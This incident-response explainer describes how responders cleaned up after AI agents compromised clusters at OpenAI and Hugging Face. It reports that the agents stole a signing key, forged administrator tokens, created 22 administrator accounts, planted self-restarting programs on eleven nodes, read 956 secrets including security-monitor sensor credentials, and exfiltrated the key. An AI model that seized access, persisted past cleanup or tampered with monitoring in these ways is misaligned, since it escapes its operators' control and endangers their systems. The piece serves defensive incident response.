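Cutting access comes first because an attacker who is still connected can steal more, destroy evidence or watch the response. Disconnecting a machine is usually better than switching it off, which erases its memory.

Responders have to collect evidence before rebuilding a machine because a rebuild wipes the disk. OpenAI was able to link its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July because its responders had preserved the files from the outside storage account before removing them.

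Rebuilding is safer than deleting whatever looks suspicious, because an attacker with root could have changed any file on the machine. Hatagale reports that at Hugging Face, the agents had set up self-restarting programs on eleven nodes, so deleting pods would not have removed those programs. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised nodes. OpenAI reimaged its own and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage.

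Operators should issue new credentials last, because an intruder who still controls a machine can steal them as soon as they arrive. They should revoke the old ones in the first step. The gap can leave a service offline for hours, so an operator may want to keep an old key working until the new one is ready. That is a reasonable risk for a key with few permissions, but not for one that can create administrators.

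Responders should replace every credential the attackers could have read, not just the ones they used. The 956 secrets that agents read at OpenAI included Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the sensor credentials, but an attacker with such credentials might be able to interfere with the alerts that responders rely on. This is another reason to keep a copy of the logs outside the affected environment.

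### The signing key that agents used again

Incomplete cleanup is especially dangerous when the attackers have stolen a signing key. Agents stole one from OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory server on 13 July, and it was still in a readable part of the cache on 19 July. The agents who found it there became administrators without needing a new flaw in Artifactory.

After describing this renewed access, OpenAI reports the takeover of a Kubernetes cluster on the same day. Other agents used a kernel flaw that day to take over a node, and OpenAI does not make clear how much of the later damage depended on the forged token.

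The early July rebuild could not have removed material that agents left a week later. The failure was that nobody noticed the second compromise, so nobody cleaned up after it. Half an hour after stealing the key, the agents used a forged token to query eight administrator-only functions. Artifactory had not issued that token, so comparing administrator activity with the server's record of issued tokens might have exposed the forgery.

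Only replacing the key would have made every copy useless. Deleting the files from the cache would not have been enough, because the agents had also sent the key to an outside site. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, which was necessary but did not invalidate the stolen key.
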